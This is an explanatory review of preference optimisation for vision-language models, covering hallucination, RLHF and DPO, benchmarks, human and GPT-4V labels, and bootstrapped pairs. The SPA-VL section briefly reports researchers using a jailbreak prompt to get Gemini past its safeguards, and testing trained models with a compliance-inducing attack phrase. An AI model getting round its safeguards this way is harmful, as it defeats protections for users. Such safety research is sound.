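# Preference optimisation for vision-language models, including bootstrapped and self-improvement methods

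## How vision-language models are trained and why they describe things that are not there

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. A user supplies a photograph and a question, and the model writes an answer piece by piece. The answer is often fluent but partly wrong. It might mention a bench or a second dog that the photograph does not show. Researchers call this a hallucination. Hallucinations do the most harm when nobody checks the picture, for instance when a blind person relies on the description. OpenAI's GPT-4V was the strongest vision-language model in late 2023, yet people who checked its answers to 146 test questions by hand found obvious hallucinations in 45.9% of them (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023, *RLHF-V*).

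Preference optimisation is one way of correcting this. It trains the model on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same image and question, with the better one marked. Training makes the better (chosen) answer more probable relative to the worse (rejected) one. Developers had used this method on text chatbots for several years when *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) extended it to images. The many variants that followed in 2024 differ most in the preference signal, meaning whatever decides which answer is better. Paid annotators or a stronger model can supply this signal. In bootstrapped preference optimisation, the model being trained produces the rejected answers. In self-improvement, it writes its own answers and also supplies much or all of the preference signal.

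### The parts of LLaVA-1.5 and its training

Most of the 2024 experiments start from one small open model, LLaVA-1.5. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, trained it on public data in about a day on a single machine with eight graphics processors, which probably explains much of its popularity. Other models soon overtook it. In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (March 2024), LLaVA-1.5 averaged 52.2 over six benchmarks, while InternLM2-XC2, whose language model is the same size, averaged 72.0. Results on LLaVA-1.5 therefore no longer reflect the state of the art, though researchers still test new designs on it, as in *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026).

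The model has an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder is a version of CLIP, a network trained on image-text pairs to match pictures with their captions. It divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into a grid of 24 by 24 squares and turns each square into a list of numbers, which gives 576 lists (*Imp*, 2024). The connector, a small two-layer network, converts each list to the length that the language model uses for a word. The language model, Vicuna v1.5 with 7 or 13 billion parameters, receives the converted lists together with the words of the question. It processes the lists as if they were words and continues the sequence, but nothing in this design forces the next word of the answer to depend on them.

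Training starts from an encoder and a language model, each already trained in its own large run. Liu and colleagues then added two stages. They first trained the connector on 558,000 captioned images, keeping the encoder and the language model frozen, as *SVIT* (2023) explains. They then trained the connector and the language model together on 665,000 examples of instructions with good answers. The two stages took about 6 and 20 hours on eight A100 processors.

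The second stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to reproduce good example answers. Much of the data comes from existing collections of questions about images, and 40,000 of the examples are conversations without an image. Another 158,000 examples come from the original LLaVA project, whose developers had GPT-4 write dialogues about photographs. That version of GPT-4 handled only text, so it worked from captions and the coordinates of labelled objects. Sun and colleagues point out that some of the dialogues misdescribe the picture in ways that an automatic filter cannot easily catch.

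### Hallucination and its suspected causes

Here, a hallucination is a statement in an answer that the image contradicts or does not support. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes these two cases in captions, which can name an object that is definitely absent or one whose presence cannot be verified from the image.

Sun and colleagues give the example of a parked motorcycle with no rider. When asked the gender of the person riding it, the original LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and a version with better fine-tuning data answered that it was a man. Their preference-trained version improved on this by declining to guess, but it still discussed what the rider's gender might be and never stated outright that there was no rider.

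Invented objects get most of the attention because they are the easiest errors to count, but when annotators corrected about 1,400 answers for Yu and colleagues, only 41.2% of the corrections concerned objects. Another 20.3% concerned positions and 16.5% concerned numbers, with the rest spread over attributes, actions and miscellaneous errors.

The usual explanation is that models train on far more text than images, so the statistics of words can outweigh what is in the picture. Sun and colleagues compare the 150,000 image dialogues used to train the original LLaVA with the more than 100 million examples in Flan, a collection of text instructions. *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization* (Pi, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the finished model as a mixture of two distributions, one learned from text and one from the later image training,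 in which the text distribution dominates when the visual signal is weak.

They illustrate this with a photograph of a bear. As they added more random noise to the image features, the probability of "bear" fell and the probabilities of "person", "man", "people" and "woman" rose, until these common words became more probable than "bear". The example shows the proposed mechanism at work, but only for a single picture.

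The idea that models name absent objects because they rely on patterns in text is older than large language models. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) studied captioning systems using two auxiliary models, one that predicted words from the image alone and one that predicted each word from the words before it. One system had produced "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture without a fork. The image-only model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table for this picture, while the text-only model predicted fork. Among the systems compared, those that hallucinated more tended to make errors that a text-only model would also make.

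This slightly weakens the explanation based on proportions. Those systems had not gone through text pretraining on anything like today's scale, and the text-only model in the study had learned from the captions themselves. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) also traces hallucination to the image data. It examined four models whose instruction data derive mostly from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. Roughly half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most frequent kinds in COCO. In pictures with a dining table, more than half were among the ten kinds that most often appear alongside one. Part of this is to be expected, because common objects also come up more often in correct statements. There is good evidence that word statistics distort descriptions, but weaker evidence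 that those statistics come from text pretraining rather than from the captions and dialogues of the image stages.

The March 2024 comparison tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on its six benchmarks with and without the images. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, the model scored 34.4 with the image and 29.9 without it, where random choice gives 22.1. On MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, it scored 65.0 with the image and 19.5 without it. The small drop on MMMU is as much a fault of the questions as of the model, since many of them do not need the picture. Still, it shows that a model can score respectably with weak grounding, the degree to which an answer depends on what the image shows.

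There are rival explanations for hallucination, and which is right affects what preference training could fix. Liu and colleagues suspect that a model learns to write about details it cannot detect when its training descriptions mention things too small to make out at its resolution. In their experiments, hallucination in descriptions fell markedly when they raised the resolution to 448 by 448 pixels, though they give no figure for the reduction. On POPE, a test of yes/no questions about objects, the 13B model gained at most half a point.

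Yu and colleagues found stronger evidence for this. They fine-tuned their own model on 1,200 long image descriptions written by GPT-4V, a much more capable model. Afterwards, their model's answers mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. This happened even though GPT-4V's descriptions were presumably more accurate than what their model would have written unaided.

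Yu and colleagues also blame noisy web captions and random cropping of training images, which can cut out an object that the caption still mentions. But they mainly blame supervised fine-tuning, which shows a model only good answers. The model never sees a plausible wrong answer labelled as wrong, so it doesn't learn to distinguish clearly between describing and guessing. Preference pairs supply those labelled wrong answers. They can plausibly teach a model to rely less on habit, or to say less when the visual signal is poor, but they cannot add detail that the encoder failed to capture.

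### Two meanings of alignment

Nearly all of this work describes itself as "alignment", and the word covers two different aims. One is to make answers fit the image. Sun and colleagues speak of "misalignment between two modalities", meaning text that does not match the picture, and Pi and colleagues treat fidelity to the image as a new preference that has to displace an old one for the statistics of pretraining. The other aim is the one familiar from text chatbots: behaviour that fits what people want, including helpfulness and safety. (The connector stage of training often goes by "alignment" too, since it brings image features into the format of words.)

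Most papers from 2024 use "alignment" to mean the fit between answer and image. In their 2025 survey, *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues write that alignment methods were originally meant to reduce hallucinations and later took on other aims, such as improving conversation, safety and reasoning. *MM-RLHF* (2025), a collection of more than 120,000 ranked comparison pairs across many kinds of task, is part of this broader work. According to both works, few leading vision-language models had by then gone through rigorous preference training, though the survey mentions Qwen2.5-VL as one that had.

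Preference training can make a model's answers more helpful without reducing hallucination. Sun and colleagues told their annotators to pick the answer with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only to break ties. Even so, ordinary training on human preferences with a 13B reward model raised the score on a test of general answer quality from 86.3 to 93.4, while the score on a hallucination test stayed at 1.8 out of 6. The model had learned to write longer answers, which the reward model scored higher even though their content was no more accurate.

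### From human feedback to direct preference optimisation

Sun and colleagues adapted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with a supervised fine-tuned model. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give a higher score to the answer people preferred. The original model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the original model towards higher scores.

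The reward model rests on a formula by Bradley and Terry from 1952, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Let *x* stand for the image and question together, and let *r* be the score of an answer. The probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer $y_w$ to the rejected answer $y_l$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

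Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to both scores does not change the percentage.

A model that chases the score alone will find answers that fool the reward model. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

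Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The KL divergence measures how much their probabilities for answers differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty for that difference. The procedure needs a lot of memory. Sun and colleagues had to load four networks at once: the model in training, its frozen copy, the reward model, and a value model that PPO needs for its estimates.

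Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around most of this machinery. Their starting point is that the penalised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference model's probability for each possible answer by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by *Z(x)* so that the probabilities sum to one. It is optimal because the objective can be rewritten as a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, so the objective is largest when the two are identical.

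The solution is useless as it stands, because *Z(x)* is a sum over every answer the model could write. But the equation also works in the other direction, as an expression for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends on the image and question and not on the answer. Both answers in a pair share it, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains needs only one quantity for each answer, its log-ratio, which compares the answer's probability under the model in training with its probability under the frozen copy:

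$$\rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO), averaged over all pairs, is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w) - \beta\,\rho(y_l)\big)$$

Training no longer needs a reward model or reinforcement learning. It uses two networks, the model being trained ($\pi_\theta$) and the reference model, and is an ordinary classification problem over a fixed set of preference pairs.

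With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the loss starts at −log(0.5), or 0.693, because the model and its frozen copy, the reference model, are identical and so both log-ratios and the margin are 0. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen answer is now about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected answer about one twentieth as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), about 0.474. The pair's weight in the update, σ(−margin), has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.38, so training shifts towards pairs the model still ranks wrongly.

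Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one would produce the same margin and the same loss, even though the chosen answer has become less probable than it was, because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. The loss also does not take into account where an error occurs. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of all its words, so if a rejected sixty-word description contains one false object, training pushes down the probability of the whole description, including the accurate words.

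DPO also differs from RLHF in its training data, which matters for images. In RLHF the model keeps writing new answers during training and gets scores for them, whereas basic DPO learns from pairs of answers collected beforehand. Rafailov and colleagues intended both answers in a pair to come from the reference model. When that is impossible, they advise first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers, to reduce the mismatch between that model and the source of the answers. They tested DPO only on text, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the version for vision-language models, the image is one more part of *x*, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *MDPO* that training can end up ignoring the image.

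### The tests

The oldest of the few tests that recur throughout this literature is CHAIR, from the 2018 study by Rohrbach and colleagues. It checks captions against the 80 kinds of object in COCO. One version measures the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, and the other measures the share of captions that mention at least one such object. Lower is better for both. One photograph in the study shows a woman on the phone. One system's caption, "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", mentions three COCO objects (person, phone, bench), but there is no bench. A second system wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which mentions two objects, both present. Across the two captions, one of five mentions is false, so the first version gives 20%, and one of two captions contains an error, so the second gives 50%. The caption with the bench still scored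 higher on CIDEr, a standard measure of caption quality.

Current papers usually run CHAIR on 500 random COCO images, as *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) does, and ask models for detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses CHAIR.

Object HalBench applies the same two counts to longer descriptions. In Yu and colleagues' version, the model describes 300 COCO images in response to eight differently worded prompts, and ChatGPT extracts the objects mentioned in its answers.

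*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) evaluates models on 1,004 fully annotated images without using a language model as judge. For free descriptions, it reports a CHAIR score, the share of the objects present that the description covers (Cover), the share of descriptions with any hallucination (Hal), and how often the model names absent objects that annotators had listed in advance as likely hallucinations (Cog). Cover is included because a model can avoid errors by saying very little. A separate part uses yes/no questions to test whether models can correctly identify which objects are present, what attributes they have and whether they touch each other.

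MMHal-Bench has 96 questions in eight categories. Sun and colleagues chose the questions because an early LLaVA model hallucinated on them. GPT-4 scores each answer from 0 to 6 using a list of the image's contents and a human-written reference answer, without access to the image itself.

POPE, from the study by Li and colleagues, consists only of questions about whether a certain object is in the image. Half the questions are about objects that are present. The other half are about absent objects, which are chosen at random, from the most frequent objects, or from those that most often appear with the objects in the image (the "adversarial" procedure). The full version has 27,000 questions, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025).

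The remaining tests check whether a model keeps its other abilities. *MM-Vet* (2023) poses open-ended questions that combine several abilities, and GPT-4 grades the answers. *MM-Vet v2* (2024) lists the original's six abilities as recognition, knowledge, spatial awareness, language generation, reading text in images, and mathematics. LLaVA-Bench covers conversation, detailed description and complex reasoning. GPT-4 rates each answer against one by a text-only GPT-4, and the score is the model's rating as a percentage of the text-only GPT-4's rating, so it can exceed 100. MMStar came out of the March 2024 comparison and was designed to avoid questions that can be answered without the image. People checked each of its 1,500 questions to make sure that the image is necessary. *PEAR* (October 2026) still uses both MMStar and POPE.

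LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores before any preference training are a baseline for later results. *MDPO* measured the scores on Object HalBench, MMHal-Bench and AMBER, and the others come from Liu and colleagues.

| Test | Measure | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench | answers with a false object / false mentions | 54.7% / 15.9% | lower |
| MMHal-Bench | GPT-4 score, 0 to 6 | 2.19 | higher |
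| MMHal-Bench | answers with a hallucination | 57% | lower |
| AMBER | CHAIR / Hal / Cog | 7.4 / 34.7 / 4.1 | lower |
| AMBER | Cover | 51.8 | higher |
| POPE | F1 score: random / popular / adversarial | 87.3 / 86.1 / 84.2 | higher |
| MM-Vet | GPT-4 grade, 0 to 100 | 31.1 | higher |
| LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild version) | percentage of text-only GPT-4's rating | 65.4 | higher |

Small differences between papers mean little because measurements of the same model can vary. For false mentions on Object HalBench, *MDPO* also quotes an earlier figure of 25.2% for the same model.

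## Preference labels from people and from stronger models

Before developers had models judge their own answers, they got preference labels from paid annotators or from a stronger model, usually one of OpenAI's. They still use both sources.

### Labels from people

Sun and colleagues paid crowdworkers $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons. They took conversations from the LLaVA data and used their own fine-tuned model to generate new versions of the last reply, so the workers judged the kind of answer that model gives. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it to score new answers to about 72,000 questions during PPO. They named the resulting model LLaVA-RLHF.

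The reward model was the weak point. It started from a fine-tuned vision-language model with the same problem matching text to images, so it sometimes missed hallucinations. It also favoured long answers. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) calls even a decent reward model an "imperfect approximation" of what people want.

Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model text to check answers against: five captions for each COCO photograph, and written explanations of the right answer for multiple-choice questions from the A-OKVQA dataset. If an answer mentions a dog and none of the captions does, the reward model has evidence that the answer may be wrong without having to search the picture. They also penalised long answers and wrong answers to questions with a known solution. The model being trained never sees the captions, so it does not need them after training.

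With these additions, the 7B model's score on MMHal-Bench rose from 1.8 to 2.1, whereas ordinary RLHF had left it unchanged. The comparison does not separate the effect of the captions from that of the penalties. The F1 score on POPE fell from 82.7 to 81.5 and the MMBench score from 52.1 to 51.4, though the 13B version gained 2.6 points on MMBench.

Sun and colleagues also used the reward model to filter the LLaVA data. They discarded between 30% and 70% of it and fine-tuned on the rest, without any rejected answers. The score on LLaVA-Bench rose from 81.0 to at most 81.8, and the other tests hardly changed. This fits the idea that a model has to be trained on wrong answers labelled as wrong, although the reward model may have been too weak to pick out the good data.

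Choosing between two long descriptions is hard when each has its own mistakes. Yu and colleagues add that a ranking mixes what people prefer with incidental features that accompany it and random differences in wording. For RLHF-V, they asked annotators to rewrite only the wrong segments of an answer. Answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. The original became the rejected answer and the corrected version the chosen one, so the two differ only in the corrections.

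They also changed how DPO computes an answer's log-probability. Let *u* be the tokens in unchanged segments, *c* the tokens in corrected segments, and $p_i$ the probability of token *i* given the image, the question and the tokens before it. Then

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i \in u} \log p_i + \gamma \sum_{i \in c} \log p_i\Big], \qquad N = |u| + \gamma\,|c|$$

With $\gamma = 5$, each corrected token counts five times as much as an unchanged one. In a 60-token description with 4 corrected tokens, those 4 make up 7% of the answer but 20/76, or 26%, of the weight. Dividing by *N* stops longer answers from gaining an advantage.

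The base model was Muffin, a 13B model from the same group. People checked its answers to 146 questions and found hallucinations in 74.7% of them, compared with 55.5% after the full procedure. The 34.8% reduction given in the paper's abstract covers only errors about objects, which fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. Half of the overall improvement came from fine-tuning Muffin on VQAv2, a large set of short questions with answers written by people. That step used no preferences and had already brought the overall rate down to 65.1%. It did not reduce errors about objects, so the drop in those errors can be attributed to the corrections.

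The special loss contributed little. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs gave 57.5%, a difference of three answers out of 146. A small difference makes sense, because the unchanged words appear in both answers and largely cancel when DPO subtracts one log-ratio from the other. The form of the labels probably mattered more. With 200 corrected answers, Yu and colleagues matched the hallucination rate they got from about 2,200 of the LLaVA-RLHF rankings. Some of that advantage may be because the corrected answers were Muffin's own, while the ranked answers came from another model.

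Training on corrections also made models less likely to hallucinate objects that usually appear in a scene. Yu and colleagues took ten common objects for each of four settings, such as kitchens and streets, and compared how often models hallucinated them in that setting and in general. The rate was 9.2 points higher in these settings for LLaVA-1.5 and 5.0 points higher for GPT-4V, but only 1.7 points higher for RLHF-V. However, RLHF-V scored lower than Muffin on complex reasoning in LLaVA-Bench, with 91.6 against 97.7.

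A better starting model can matter more than preference training. In the same human check, LLaVA-RLHF hallucinated in 72.6% of its answers, compared with 61.0% for LLaVA-1.5, which had no preference training.

### Labels from GPT-4 and GPT-4V

In *Silkie*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4V to judge answers. They collected 80,258 instructions from nine datasets, which include everyday photographs, documents and medical images. For each instruction, they collected one answer from each of four models drawn at random from a pool of twelve. GPT-4V rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and they ranked the answers by their average rating. Four answers give six preference pairs, minus any ties, so the resulting dataset, VLFeedback, has several times more pairs than instructions.

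Because VLFeedback averages its ratings, an answer rated 5, 3 and 5 beats one rated 3, 4 and 5, even though the second is more faithful to the image. Its preference labels therefore reflect general quality, of which accuracy is one part.

As a check, three people compared 100 pairs and agreed with GPT-4V 83.1% of the time on average. GPT-4V was also one of the twelve models in the pool, and it gave its own answers an average score of 4.70, compared with 3.98 for the next best model. It was probably the best of the twelve, but Li, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that its ratings may favour its own style and detailed answers.

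They then trained Qwen-VL-Chat, an open 7B model, with DPO and called the result Silkie. For comparison, they trained two other versions in which a simple rule picked the chosen answer. The table includes MME, a set of yes/no questions with separate scores for perception (such as reading text in images) and cognition (such as arithmetic and code). Higher scores are better throughout the table.

| Chosen answer | MME perception | MME cognition | MMHal-Bench | MM-Vet |
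|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 1440.5 | 362.5 | 2.89 | 45.7 |
| The longest | 1393.8 | 355.4 | 2.59 | 44.5 |
| Always GPT-4V's | 1460.9 | 353.6 | 2.81 | 45.9 |
| The one GPT-4V rated higher (Silkie) | 1539.6 | 397.1 | 3.02 | 49.9 |

GPT-4V's ratings were evidently worth more than its answers. But the gain on MMHal-Bench, the one hallucination test here, is small.

Li, Xie and colleagues also compared their AI labels with the human labels from RLHF-V, using 1,400 preference pairs from each dataset. The RLHF-V pairs reduced hallucination on MMHal-Bench but lowered the scores for MM-Vet and MME cognition. The VLFeedback pairs raised the scores for MM-Vet and MME perception and barely changed the MMHal-Bench score. The researchers take this as a point in favour of AI labels, but the two datasets also differ in their questions and answers, and each improved the abilities it was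 designed to improve.

In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to correct a model's own descriptions of images. Their method, HA-DPO, takes the images from Visual Genome, where people have labelled about 21 objects per image along with attributes and relationships. GPT-4 compares each description with these labels, marks the false sentences and writes a corrected version. It receives only text, so its information about the image comes from Visual Genome's annotators.

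Zhao and colleagues first used the model's original description as the rejected answer and GPT-4's correction as the chosen one. The two differed in style as well as accuracy, and the difference in style dominated training. Eventually the model repeated the same word or sentence. They solved this by having GPT-4 rewrite both answers while keeping the errors in the rejected one. This gave them 16,000 pairs from 2,000 images.

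In a hand check of about 250 sentences, 88.8% of those GPT-4 flagged as hallucinations really were. This rose to 97.8% when people supplied extra facts about each image. The training pairs relied on the Visual Genome labels alone, so perhaps one in nine of GPT-4's corrections changed a true statement.

The accuracy of MiniGPT-4, an early open model, on the random part of POPE rose from 51.1% to 86.1%. The original model had answered "yes" to 98.7% of the questions, so it mainly learned to say no. The share of false sentences in its descriptions fell only from 47.3% to 44.4%. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, that share fell from 36.7% to 34.0%, but its MME cognition score also fell, from 355.7 to 313.9.

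*Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports CHAIR scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B after training on each dataset. With VLFeedback, 13.2% of the objects the model mentioned were not in the image, compared with 10.0% with HA-DPO. The HA-DPO dataset is far smaller but did better, presumably because all of it concerns hallucination.

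### Preference data for refusing harmful requests

Preference pairs can also teach a model to refuse harmful requests, which is part of the second meaning of alignment. An early dataset of this kind, VLSafe, had 5,874 samples made with GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to *A Survey of Multimodal Large Language Model from A Data-centric Perspective* (2024).

In *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a much larger dataset, with 100,788 samples in 53 categories of harm. Google's Gemini wrote a question about each image and then two harder versions. Gemini normally avoids harmful content, so they used a jailbreak prompt to get round its safeguards. Twelve models supplied the answers, and GPT-4V picked the better of two for harmlessness and helpfulness, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. People agreed with its choices 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the type of question. It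 is probably easier to judge whether an answer assists a fraud than which of two descriptions is better. Even so, an automatic classifier rated 11.7% of the chosen answers as unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones.

Before preference training, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 44.2% of the 265 questions in the SPA-VL test. The best version trained with DPO gave none. Training on about 1,000 pairs lowered the rate to 26.0%, and 5,000 lowered it to 1.9%. A model could also reach zero by refusing every question, but helpfulness scores on a separate set of questions from Anthropic rose from 51 with 100 pairs to 70 with 90,000. Much of the original problem was unrelated to images, since before this training the model complied with 98% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a text-only test.

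*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies reinforcement learning from human feedback to the same problem and claims to be the first comprehensive framework for multimodal safety alignment. Zhang and colleagues had already trained models on safety preferences with both PPO and DPO, so whether it was first depends on what counts as comprehensive.

### Larger human datasets and rubrics

*MM-RLHF* returned to human annotators on a larger scale. More than 50 annotators spent two months on about 30,000 questions about images, videos and safety, and eight experts checked their work. The annotators scored and ranked answers from strong models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gave their reasons. If all the answers to a question were poor, they wrote a correct one, and if all were good, they added an error to one.

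The argument for this expense is that models are poor judges. On 170 test pairs, GPT-4o picked the answer people preferred 74% of the time, while a 7B reward model trained on the new labels did so 85% of the time. The reward model had an advantage because it was trained on preferences from the same annotators who decided which test answers were better. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 56% on short questions to 95% on long answers. Most hallucination research deals with long descriptions, where GPT-4o seems to do well, though the test had only ten questions of each type.

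The reward model writes a critique before it gives a score, and its scores then adjust the DPO loss. If $\delta$ is the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, the usual constant $\beta$ becomes

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\big(1 + w\,(1 - e^{-k\delta})\big)$$

where *w* and *k* are settings. A pair with no gap keeps the original $\beta_0$, and a pair with a very large gap approaches $(1+w)\beta_0$, so clear-cut pairs have more influence.

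Training on a large and varied set of rankings cut the average rate of unsafe behaviour in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, from 40.2% to 13.9% and raised its conversation scores. Hallucination, which RLHF-V had targeted with only 1,400 corrections, changed much less. The share of MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination stayed at 38.5%, and the share of descriptions with a false object fell from 44.0% to 41.7%.

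*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) divides the labelling between stronger and weaker models. Frontier models write a checklist, or rubric, for each image and question. Each item has a criterion, a reference answer and a weight from 1 to 3, and is classed as essential or additional. The model in training writes several answers. An open model then scores each answer on every item as 0, 0.5 or 1, repeats the scoring twice, and takes the median.

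Suppose an answer to a question about a chart is graded on two essential items, each with weight 3, and one additional item with weight 1. An answer that satisfies the first item, half satisfies the second and omits the third scores 3 + 1.5 + 0 = 4.5 out of 7. A chosen answer can fall partly short on at most one essential item. A rejected answer must fail an essential item completely or fall partly short on two, and it must score sufficiently lower than the chosen answer.

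Rubrics raised the average accuracy of the open judge, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, from 71.7% to 74.8% on five tests of preference judgement, about level with GPT-5.4 at 74.9%. Training the same model on the resulting pairs raised its average on three tests of diagrams, charts and reasoning from 81.1 to 82.7, a modest gain for such an elaborate procedure. Training it on pairs that depended only on whether the final result was right lowered the average from 81.1 to 75.8.

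### Objections to outside labels

The most obvious objection to human labels is the time they take. Annotators for *MM-RLHF* spent more than eight minutes on average on each long question, so the 9,575 long questions about images took over 1,270 hours. Defenders can reply that a few labels of the right kind can help a lot, as the 200 corrections in RLHF-V suggest, and that a reward model trained on a few labels can score many new answers. Using GPT-4V as the labeller removes most of the human work, and later projects use open models instead.

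The problem with AI labels is that the student may inherit the teacher's mistakes. GPT-4V disagreed with people on about one pair in six, and its own answers often contained hallucinations. But a judge only has to recognise the better of two answers, not write a perfect one, and Silkie learned more from GPT-4V's ratings than from its answers. Facts from outside the teacher also help, such as captions, Visual Genome labels or the trusted human annotations that Yu, Hong and colleagues include in some of their rubrics. Human labels can also help a model outperform the best available teacher in a narrow area. On Object HalBench, 12.2% of RLHF-V's descriptions named objects that were not in the image, compared with 13.6% of GPT-4V's.

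The objection most relevant to self-improvement is that outside answers may be unlike anything the model would write. The model can then lower the DPO loss by learning a style, as the breakdown in HA-DPO showed, and the rejected answers may contain errors it never makes. When Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA on their corrections of Muffin's answers, LLaVA's hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms. For Muffin itself, the drop after the VQAv2 stage was about 15%. Researchers have since tested this objection more directly by training models on their own current answers.

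Answers from other models can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA on different sets of about 10,000 safety pairs, then attacked each trained model by adding a phrase that pushes it to comply. The attack worked 65.4% of the time when the training answers came only from the three safest models, 60.8% when they came from the five least safe, and 6.5% when they came from all twelve.

A model may also generate no good answers to choose from. In one *MM-RLHF* experiment, LLaVA-OneVision-7B generated eight answers to each question and reward models ranked them. On some hard multiple-choice questions all eight were wrong, and the overall gains were far smaller than those from the human-labelled data. But the human-labelled answers came from much stronger models, so the experiment does not show whether the labels or the answers caused the difference.

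## Bootstrapped preference optimisation and deliberately provoked errors

Researchers can build a preference pair without having anyone rank the answers, by taking an answer that is probably good and deliberately producing a worse one. Bootstrapped preference optimisation (BPO), which Pi and colleagues published in March 2024, does this on a large scale. It takes the chosen answers from existing training datasets and has the model being trained produce the rejected ones.

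### How BPO makes its pairs

Pi and colleagues took about 168,000 examples, each with an image, a question and an answer, from three datasets. ShareGPT-V supplied 57,906 detailed captions, LLaVAR supplied 55,445 questions and answers about text-heavy images, and LLaVA-Instruct, part of the original LLaVA data, supplied 54,359 conversations. The existing answer served as the chosen one, and one of two procedures produced the rejected answer.

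In image-weakened prompting, Pi and colleagues add random noise to CLIP's image features, rather than to the image itself, before LLaVA answers the question. As in their bear example, the model then relies more on associations learned in training and mentions more objects that are not in the image.

Error injection uses only text. Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA, receives the question, the good answer and an instruction to pretend that it can see the image. It has to change details such as objects, colours and numbers while keeping the result common in reality. The prompt includes a few worked examples.

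One of these examples is about a close-up of a wristwatch. The original answer describes a circular face, a black leather strap, a silver-coloured case and a white dial with black Arabic numerals, and says the hands are not visible. The rewritten answer describes a rectangular face, a brown strap, a gold-coloured case and a black dial with white Roman numerals, and says the hands point towards three o'clock. With image-weakened prompting on the same photograph, LLaVA might still make out a watch but guess the strap, the numerals and the time. The original answer would be the chosen one in both pairs.

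The rewritten answer follows the original closely, so the two differ mainly in their facts. An answer from the degraded image can also differ in length and style, but its mistakes are ones that LLaVA tends to make. Injected errors are not always realistic. Another example in the prompt turns an old man crossing a busy street into a woman running towards a car on a street without cars.

Pi and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5 on the pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, so the new part of BPO is its data. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training took about 17 hours for the 7B model and 28 for the 13B model on eight GPUs. STIC, a self-training method from the same year, also uses corrupted images to produce rejected answers.

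| Test | 7B before | 7B after BPO | 13B before | 13B after BPO | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 31.7 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 41.4 | higher |
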